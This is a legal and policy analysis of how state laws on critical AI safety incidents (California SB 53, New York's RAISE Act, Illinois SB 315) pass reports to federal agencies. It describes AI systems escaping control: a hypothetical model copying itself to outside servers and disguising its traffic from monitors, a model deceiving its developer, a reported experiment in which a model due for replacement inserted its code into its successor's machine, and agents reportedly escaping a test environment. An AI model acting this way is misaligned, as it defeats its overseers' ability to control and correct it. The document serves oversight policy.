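# How state reports of critical AI safety incidents reach federal responders

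## Who must report AI incidents, and who would respond

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to a state office. All three laws call these "critical safety incidents", and they include deaths or injuries caused by a model that its developer no longer controls. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

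A state office can do little alone about such a model. The software may be running on servers in several states or countries, and tracing an intrusion across networks is largely federal work. But these laws require the developer to tell only the state, except when an incident puts lives in imminent danger, and state officials decide whether to tell the federal government. This arrangement, called a state-first channel, depends on a relay, in which someone in the state office passes the report, or its substance, to a federal agency that can act on it.

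### Why governments want incident reports

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill, and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that because even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every serious harm, governments need to learn what happens once people are using a model. At present, companies know far more about that than regulators do. Collecting reports in one place would narrow the gap, and regulators could use them to warn users, work out fixes with the industry, and judge whether a new rule is worth its cost.

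The study drew its examples from older fields. Pilots and other aviation workers send confidential safety reports to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Reports of vehicle defects go to the federal highway safety agency, those of vaccine reactions to a system run by two federal health agencies, and those of cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The states borrowed the design of these federal systems, but a state legislature cannot assign a federal agency a new task, so the states had reports sent to their own offices.

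Another difference is that most of those older systems serve slow learning, in which analysts spot a fault after many similar reports. An AI system out of control would require something closer to an emergency call. California's lawmakers seem to have wanted reports to serve both purposes. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, they wrote that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same sentence but omits "assess, and respond". New York's lawmakers therefore promised less in their findings, though a drafting change is weak evidence that they intended something different.

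### Why the states legislated before Congress

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. In 2025 it considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, leaving states free to pass their own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Trump administration has since tried to restrain the states by other means. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws. The administration argues that differing state rules slow American companies in their race with China. CSIS argues nearly the opposite, that the states have been testing versions of a law that Congress could copy.

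California enacted SB 53, a much weaker bill than the vetoed one, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026 to further a national standard they found lacking in Washington. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* quotes Governor JB Pritzker blaming Congress and the president, who had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation.

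All three state laws leave room for a federal standard to replace their own reporting requirements. Each contains a federal equivalence clause, which lets a developer satisfy the state reporting duty by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. The clause has little use until a suitable federal standard exists.

### The three laws and the offices that receive reports

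Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the general effective date, though the duties to publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors don't start until 2028. The incident-reporting section has no later date, so it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's reporting duty takes effect the same day, according to a note in the codified text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

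| Law | Reporting duty begins | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |

The three laws cover the same companies. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

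It is hard to establish from outside how many companies that means. In an analysis that runs to June 2026, CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI, as of May 2026, and found only three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The count does not cover training runs that had no estimate or models that came later.

Every frontier developer, regardless of size, must report incidents. But in New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek a penalty for an unreported incident only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

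Every three months, or on another schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. These summaries are confidential. They matter because a model can do damage before its developer has released it to anyone.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The incident definition rests on another one. In all three laws a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

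- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Lawmakers excluded information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to it. They also did not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

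A critical safety incident is then any one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorization, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts; whoever holds them can run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
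4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The weight-theft, catastrophic-harm and loss-of-control categories all require that harm has already occurred. This requirement was a late concession to the bill's opponents. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the bill's final days, lists many amendments made to meet their concerns, including one that narrowed certain incident categories to events "that actually result in harm".

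The effect is clearest for loss of control, which the laws do not define. The committee described it as a model operating in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer. Suppose a model copies itself to a server outside the company and the engineers cannot reach it. Nobody has to report this under the loss-of-control category until a person is hurt. If the same model then stole more than $1 billion, the theft would be reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. A theft of $200 million probably would not be reportable. The text does not specify whether the harm itself has to pass the threshold, but it is difficult to read a definition built around those numbers any other way.

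That leaves deception as the only category that can cover a near miss. The model must deceive the developer, so fooling only a customer or an outside website would not qualify. The episode must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and in practice the company is the first to judge whether it does. The exception for evaluations excludes most of the well-known cases. For example, the committee described an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. A developer would not have to report a result like this, because researchers had staged the situation to see what the model would do.

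### Who in the federal government could respond

If a report reaches the federal government, several agencies could use it, each within a mandate that Congress or the executive branch wrote for other purposes.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), could warn the operators of threatened networks, share technical signs of the intrusion and help victims clear their systems. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a related four-hour simulation in 2024, in which the agency and private companies worked through a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. But CISA relies mostly on private companies to cooperate, and it has no general power to order a developer to switch a model off.

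The FBI investigates computer crime. It could obtain warrants for logs and seize servers running a stray copy of the model. The wider DHS could coordinate federal help if the damage spread to power, transport or hospitals, much as it does after a natural disaster.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, knows the models better than any other part of the federal government. It tests them under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and could advise other agencies on what an escaped model could do. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, by the CNN reporter Gold, reported that CAISI had roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million in annual funding in the summer of 2026. According to Gold, the White House had also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. If that instruction still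 held during an emergency, CAISI's testers would be absent from the meetings where agencies coordinated their response.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute assigned any of these agencies the job of responding to an AI system out of control. At a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December, members were still discussing whether existing law might be enough (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Democrats signaled a desire for new safeguards, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Lawmakers have introduced bills that would change this. One, introduced after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another organization, would authorize the government to shut down or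 restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another, reported in November, would create a cyber and AI review board and tighten coordination between CISA and technology companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

The government can still act without an assigned responder. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. Officials can improvise in this way when they already know about a problem and agree on who should act, but Gold found little consensus in the White House on who was ultimately responsible for overseeing AI.

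Plans for responding to incidents are at an early stage. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, the task of adding AI to the government's incident-response standards. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm caused by AI systems. NIST planned to update existing cybersecurity guidance to cover the attacks and to write new recommendations for the harm. The slides' examples of malfunction include hallucinations, flattery that feeds a user's delusions, and failures in critical infrastructure, but not a model escaping its developer's control.

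The literature outside government is also thin. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined the question for the research organization RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for containing and neutralizing an AI system that has escaped human control, observes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control but very little about how to respond to it.

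### The links that already exist between states and Washington

Fusion centers, which states or cities run, already give police, emergency managers and federal staff a place to share information about threats. States set most of them up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it emerged that agencies had held related information without comparing it. DHS and the FBI place staff in the centers, so state and local officials can warn a federal analyst in person.

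The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, does similar work, but only for computer security. State and local governments use it to exchange warnings about cyber threats and get help with attacks on their own networks.

Both developed in response to terrorism, crime and hacking, and their usefulness for an AI incident depends partly on which state office holds the report. Cal OES and the Illinois agency handle emergency management and homeland security every day, which puts them in regular contact with federal counterparts. New York's reports, however, will go to a department that supervises banks and insurers.

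## What California's law says about passing reports on

SB 53 does not require Cal OES to tell federal agencies what an AI developer has reported, although Cal OES deals with those agencies regularly. The rules are in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code. Most of that section covers how reports reach the state, and subdivision (e) covers where they may go next.

### From discovery to the state's review

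A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature did not define discovery, which matters because most categories of incident depend on harm. Suppose a model escapes a company's control in March and injures somebody in April, and the company learns of the injury in May. The 15 days run from May, because before then the company knew only about the escape, which the law does not make reportable by itself. The section does not require developers to look for injuries, although a large developer must follow any procedure for identifying incidents that it has published in its safety framework.

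Cal OES has to provide a reporting mechanism that includes four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain description;
- whether it had to do with internal use of a frontier model.

A federal responder would want much more, such as which model is involved, where copies are running and whom to call at the company. Cal OES can probably ask for these, since the list seems to be a minimum. But a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" and doesn't have to. This is a small gap if the incident is over, but if the model is still running somewhere, the first report could be out of date within hours.

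Cal OES must then review the report. It may also review reports that members of the public submit through the same mechanism. The section sets no deadline for the review and requires no action afterward. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of the act, points out that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. The main option for an official alarmed by a report is therefore to tell somebody else.

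Lawmakers seem to have given little thought to the resources the review would need. They moved the job from the Attorney General to Cal OES late in the legislative process. In its cost estimate for the final version of the bill, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) still counted reviewing incident reports as work for the Attorney General's department and gave no figure for Cal OES. The department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for all its duties under the bill.

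The developer's duty to report is partly enforceable. If a large frontier developer fails to report an incident, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to meet objections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no fine if they fail to do so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) incorrectly describes the duty as applying only to large developers, though they are the only ones the act fines for not reporting.

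The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defense contract might excuse a developer from reporting an incident to the state, though at least one federal office would probably already know about it.

### The power to tell the federal government

Under subdivision (e), Cal OES or the Attorney General "may transmit" incident reports and reports from employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

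The law allows reports to be passed on to the federal government but does not require it. The word "may" looks deliberate, because the same section uses "shall" for reviewing developers' reports and for producing an annual summary. The law also sets no deadline for passing reports on, so Cal OES could forward one the day it arrives or six months later. Nor does it specify which federal agency should receive them. "The federal government" could mean CISA, the FBI, CAISI or any other federal agency.

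The bill's history suggests that subdivision (e) was meant mainly to keep California's own policymakers informed, not to alert federal responders. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July draft, explains that only the Attorney General would have seen incident reports under that draft. The committee worried that other decision-makers would therefore overlook serious risks, so it proposed letting the Attorney General share reports "when warranted" with the Governor, state departments or the Legislature. The amendment's text also included the federal government, but the committee didn't mention it when explaining the amendment, or when explaining the final bill in September. This evidence is limited, because the committee was only summarizing the provision.

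Between July and September, the drafters added the instruction to "strongly consider" certain risks. Two of the listed concerns, trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity, mostly favor withholding a report, since a description of how a company's defenses failed would help the next intruder. Public safety and national security can favor either sending or withholding it. The instruction applies "when transmitting reports", which suggests that the drafters were thinking about the dangers of sending. If a dangerous model were at large, an official could still reasonably conclude that public safety required calling the FBI that day. The law allows this, but it also gives a more cautious official reasonable grounds to wait for legal advice.

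Leaving the matter to Cal OES's discretion has some merit. No federal agency has the job of responding to an AI system out of control, so naming one in the statute would have been a guess, and a bad guess would have been hard to undo. Cal OES also has a unit suited to making the choice. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which runs the reporting portal, was already responsible under older law for coordinating the exchange of cybersecurity information, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted. But the lack of an obvious recipient does not explain why forwarding is optional, since the Legislature could have ordered Cal OES to forward urgent reports within a day to whichever federal agency it judged best.

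Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and whether they would stay confidential in federal hands is a separate problem.

The only thing Cal OES must send out is an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A federal analyst who obtained a copy might learn how many incidents there had been, but probably not which models were involved. The report would be useless as a warning, because an incident from January 2026 could first appear in it almost a year later.

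### The 24-hour rule

A different rule applies when a developer learns that a critical safety incident has put somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then disclose the incident within 24 hours to "an authority" appropriate to the nature of the incident. The statute gives law enforcement and public safety agencies with jurisdiction as examples. The FBI would be a natural choice for an intrusion that crosses state lines, and the county sheriff might be suitable for a danger confined to one town. Cal OES may well qualify too, but the developer doesn't have to choose it.

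This is the only reporting duty in the section that can lead a developer to report directly to a federal agency, and the developer decides whether to do so. If the developer calls the local police, SB 53 does not require the police to tell Cal OES or anyone in the federal government.

The rule came out of a comparison with New York. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature had then passed it, required a report within 72 hours, while SB 53 allowed 15 days. The committee asked whether a quick response needed quick reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right person to handle an imminent threat. It decided that developers should alert law enforcement first, because the police could respond faster than the Attorney General. When lawmakers later gave the reports to Cal OES, the committee kept this argument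 and changed only the office's name. The argument was a good one when it concerned a prosecutor's office, but it is weaker when applied to an agency that manages emergencies.

Lawmakers also loosened the timing a little. The July amendment called for disclosure "as soon as practicable, and in no event later than 24 hours", but the final law kept only the 24-hour limit.

A more serious problem is that the rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories require harm, so in most cases the developer has to warn of imminent harm only after the model has already hurt somebody. The Institute for Law & AI reads the rule in much the same way. It says that when the rule applies, harm has probably already occurred and more is imminent, except where the model has deceived its developer. The committee explained the 24-hour rule with the example of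 a company detecting that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon. Under the enacted definition, a weapon that has harmed no one is not yet "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the rule would not cover that example unless the model had also deceived its developer.

A court could try to read the rule more broadly. The act tells courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings mention "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". But liberal construction works best on vague words, and "causing death or bodily injury" is not vague. The drafting history also supports the narrower reading. The July draft counted any theft of model weights as an incident, even if no one was hurt, and it counted a loss of control that damaged only property. Lawmakers removed both provisions, and a judge would be reluctant to restore them.

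### Whether the 15-day report is still due

If the 24-hour rule does apply and the developer calls the FBI, it is not obvious whether the developer must still report to Cal OES. The 15-day duty begins "Subject to paragraph (2)", and paragraph (2) is the 24-hour rule.

This can be read to mean that the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's synopsis of the final bill says developers report within 15 days "unless" the threat is imminent, "in which case" they go to law enforcement. The Assembly floor analysis repeats this wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine also uses "unless". But twenty pages into the committee's document, the comments describe two separate steps. After alerting law enforcement, large developers "would then still have 15 days" to report to Cal OES.

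Other readers take the law to require only one report, always to the state, with a shorter deadline in an emergency. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses described a system "through OES" with deadlines of 15 days or 24 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the 15 days are "shortened to 24 hours", and CalMatters (2025) wrote that companies must report "to the state" whichever deadline applies. This reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, which leaves the choice of authority open. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) stays closer to the text and says the 24-hour disclosure goes to "the appropriate public safety authority".

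The law is probably best read as requiring the developer to make both reports. The July amendment put the two duties in separate subdivisions, with no "subject to" between them, and the committee explained them as successive steps. It gave the same explanation in September, after the wording had changed. It would also be strange if a report to another authority replaced the one to Cal OES, because Cal OES would then have no right to hear about the gravest incidents. It could not review them, count them in its annual report or pass them to a federal agency that the developer had not called. A prudent company will make both reports, but one that called the FBI and then skipped Cal OES would have a decent defense if the Attorney General tried to fine it.

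### A model that copies itself to outside servers

To see how these rules fit together, suppose that on 1 June, engineers at a large frontier developer find that one of their frontier models has copied itself to rented servers they cannot reach. Nobody was testing whether it would do this. The company's obligations depend on what happens next.

| What the company discovers | Whom it must tell | Deadline |
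|---|---|---|
| No injury, and the model did not deceive the company | Nobody | None |
| No injury, but the model deceived the company in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Cal OES | 16 June |
| One injury, discovered on 5 June, with no further danger to life | Cal OES | 20 June |
| One injury, discovered at noon on 5 June, with lives in imminent danger | An appropriate authority, and (on the better reading) Cal OES as well | Noon on 6 June for the authority; 20 June for Cal OES |
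| Lives in imminent danger, but no injury so far and no deception | Nobody | None |

In ordinary language, the company has lost control of the model, and the model's weights are now outside the company. But neither fact is reportable if nobody was hurt. The remaining category is deception, which Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the law omits. The model probably used "deceptive techniques" if it disguised its network traffic to avoid the monitoring team's notice, but probably not if it hid nothing and used a password left in a file. Even if it did use them, a company that would rather not report has an obvious reason to decide that the risk of catastrophe has not materially increased.

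Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack disclosed in July 2026, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California still has to do.

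Suppose the copy disrupts a clinic's computers and a patient receives the wrong dose. The act sets no minimum severity for "bodily injury", so one patient is enough. But the loss of control must have caused the injury, and that could take days to establish if the copy is running on somebody else's machines. The developer could argue that the 15 days do not begin until it knows this. It has to report only to Cal OES, so the federal government hears of the incident only if a state official forwards the report or the company volunteers the news. Many companies would volunteer it because they would want help, so the legal duty matters most for those that wouldn't.

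**Imminent danger to life.** Suppose the copy is inside the control system of a water plant. If it has already injured somebody and more people are at risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. If it is about to poison the supply but nobody has fallen ill, the company has no duty under section 22757.13 to tell anyone, unless the model got there by deceiving its developer in the way the fourth category describes, in which case the 24-hour rule applies at once. A reporting law ought to cover this case without relying on the company's good sense, even though it is hard to believe that a company would stay silent, and other laws might punish it if it did.

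### Summaries of risk from internal use

When a model has escaped but hurt nobody, the next document to reach Cal OES might be an internal-use summary. Large developers send these summaries through the same portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. On the usual three-month schedule, an escape in early June might come up in September, or not at all, because the summary covers risk assessments rather than individual events.

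Cal OES would then face an obstacle, because subdivision (e) gives it the power to transmit incident reports and employee reports but does not mention internal-use summaries. Another part of the section orders Cal OES to restrict access to reports about internal use to "personnel with a specific need to know". The Legislature did not specify whose personnel, so one could argue that a CAISI tester trying to contain the model would qualify. The law does not expressly ban sharing the summaries. But lawmakers expressly permitted sharing the other two kinds of document, and a careful lawyer at Cal OES would probably treat the omission of the third as deliberate.

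The restriction may apply more broadly than lawmakers intended. It covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", which could include an incident report in which the developer says the incident arose from internal use. Officials could then send the report to the federal government under one provision, but would have to limit it to the few people who need it under another. Cal OES could satisfy both provisions by sending the report to a named federal official with a reason to see it, but not by circulating it throughout an agency.

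The July draft would have required large developers to publish their assessments of internal-use risk on their own websites, where federal agencies could have read them without the state passing them on. Companies objected, and by September lawmakers had replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to Cal OES. There are good reasons for secrecy, since details of what an unreleased model can do and how its developer guards it would help a thief. But lawmakers could have kept these documents from the public while still giving federal agencies access, and they did not clearly provide for that.

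### Employees who go to a federal authority

SB 53 also protects some employees who take information directly to a federal authority or the Attorney General. A frontier developer may not forbid or punish such a disclosure by a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

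That danger need not have hurt anyone yet. When the model copies itself on 1 June and injures nobody, the company may have no duty to tell anyone, but a covered engineer could report it to the FBI the same day with legal protection. The engineer would still need grounds to believe that the danger met the act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI expects this requirement to discourage people from reporting, because the harm a new kind of model might do is very hard to estimate.

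It is also unclear which employees the act protects. It covers those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which, according to the Institute for Law & AI, could mean only part of a company's safety team or almost anyone who works on information security. The whistleblower chapter gives the broader reading some support because it has its own, wider definition of an incident, under which a theft of weights counts even if it damages only property. The July version of the bill protected every employee, along with outside firms that assess catastrophic risks and those firms' staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. SB 53 now gives no protection to outside testers, who are among the people most likely to notice a model misbehaving before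 its release. Employees outside the covered group can fall back on California's general whistleblower law, which protects them if they tell a government agency about a violation of the act, but not if they report an escape that breaks no law.

Like Cal OES, an employee who decides to report to the federal government would have to guess which agency would take the report seriously. The act does not define "federal authority". The phrase is broad, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that it necessarily includes members of Congress, and observes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

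The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for punishing a whistleblower, which would not trouble a large developer. A lawsuit is a better deterrent. The employee can seek damages and ask a court to block the punishment while the case continues. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who would rather not deal with a federal agency can go to the Attorney General, but then the information is with the state again, and subdivision (e) lets officials decide whether to pass it on.

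## How New York and Illinois differ

From 1 January 2027, a developer will have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California but only 72 hours to report it to New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three states define an incident identically, so a model that escapes without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer is no more reportable in New York or Illinois than in California. The two newer laws differ from California's in how soon a report arrives, which office receives it and how freely that office can share it.

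### New York's deadlines

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains the RAISE Act's reporting rules. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it did.

Without the reasonable-belief test, the clock would run only from a determination, and a company could delay it by postponing that determination. Under the test, the clock depends on the facts the company has, whatever it has concluded from them. A developer could still argue that the word "or" lets it use the later deadline, but a court would probably reject that reading because it would make the test pointless.

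New York's test may also start the reporting period earlier than California's "discovery" does. If a runaway model disrupts a clinic's computers and a patient receives the wrong dose, California's period might not start until the developer knows that the model caused the injury. In New York, the developer needs only good reason to think so, which it might have days sooner.

New York copied California's rule that a developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours of imminent danger to life. As in California, the rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. New York also kept the phrase "Subject to", which makes it unclear whether a developer that has called the police must still report to the state. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), says it must, within the usual 72 hours. The statute is less explicit,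 but this is the more sensible reading, since the state office could otherwise miss the most urgent cases.

Reports require as little information as California's, and updates are again optional. But New York's office may consider extra reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information", under the New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026). It could use this power to require developers to report where copies of a model are running and to send updates while the incident continues.

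The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, also requires large developers to give the office the names and contact details of three people. The main contact must handle inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". A federal investigator who reached the New York office could at least find out whom to call at the company.

However, the act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York State. Most models on general sale in the United States would be covered. An unreleased model that a company trains and uses only in California might not be, unless some of the work happens in New York or an escaped copy ends up on a server there. New York may therefore have no right to a report of an incident involving a company's newest model.

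### What New York may tell federal agencies

Under the New York State Senate's text, the office "may transmit" incident reports and internal-use summaries "to other governmental entities at their discretion", but it is not required to. There is no deadline for doing so, and the quoted sentence does not mention the federal government.

Federal agencies are governmental entities in ordinary English, so the office can almost certainly send them reports. But the provision names only one recipient, the state Attorney General, and the office need only consider sending the report there. An official reading the provision in a hurry could therefore overlook federal agencies. The California and Illinois laws explicitly mention "the federal government".

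New York's lawmakers did mention "federal authorities" in the section's federal equivalence clause. A developer that reports under a designated federal standard must send New York a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal government. The federal government would then learn of incidents without depending on the state, but only if a suitable federal standard exists and the developer opts into it.

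In other ways, New York's wording makes it easier to pass information on than California's does. The statute suggests that the office consider how severe the incident is, whether risks are continuing and whether it needs to coordinate with other agencies. In an emergency, all three factors favor passing the information on. New York's office "may consider" certain risks, such as exposing trade secrets, whereas Cal OES must "strongly consider" them when it transmits a report.

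New York also expressly allows the office to share internal-use summaries, which California's sharing provision leaves out. Suppose a company writes in its summary that an unreleased model has repeatedly tried to get around its monitoring, but does not consider this a reportable incident. The New York office could send that summary to CAISI the day it arrived. The office must limit access to "personnel authorized to know the information", but it could presumably authorize a CAISI tester.

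Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, and they stay exempt when the office sends them to another governmental entity. This protects copies held by other New York agencies but gives less protection to a copy at CISA, because a state legislature cannot amend the federal Freedom of Information Act. CISA would have to rely on that act's own exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

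The exemption for internal-use assessments appears to contain a drafting error. It covers assessments reported under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as lawmakers must have meant it, and other exemptions might protect the same material. But until the legislature fixes the mismatch, a company's lawyer who notices it has a reason to keep the summaries short.

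From 1 January 2028, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. The required recipients are the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of one committee in each house, and do not include any federal agency.

### From homeland security to financial regulation

New York's legislature originally chose different recipients. Under the version it passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), large developers would have reported to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The deadline was already 72 hours, but much else was different:

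- An event could be reportable before anybody was hurt. The bill listed the theft or "escape" of model weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorized use, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Any of these counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.
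- There was no separate 24-hour rule, no exemption from the public records law for incident reports, and no provision on sharing them with other governments.

A model that copied itself to rented servers outside the company would probably have been reportable under this bill, even if it did no damage there. The homeland security division would have known within three days.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she had proposed replacing the text with the exact wording of California's law, and legislators negotiated the return of some stronger provisions.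 In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she promised a new office to receive incident reports. According to Wiley, legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment repealed the June text and placed the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

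Neither Hochul's complaint about specificity nor the wish to match California explains this choice. A specific bill could still send reports to emergency managers, and California sends its reports to an emergency office. The department does have some practical advantages. It can charge large developers for the cost of running the office, so the work need not compete with other items in the state budget. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

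The department has less suitable federal contacts. Its usual counterparts supervise banks and financial markets, while emergency and homeland security officials work with DHS, CISA and the FBI. The RAISE Act does not stop the department from calling any of these agencies, or from asking the state's homeland security division to do so. But under the June version, the report would have gone straight to the division. Now someone at a financial regulator has to recognize the danger and decide whom to tell. In an emergency, finding the right person might take a few hours, and the delay would be longer if the staff did not see the urgency.

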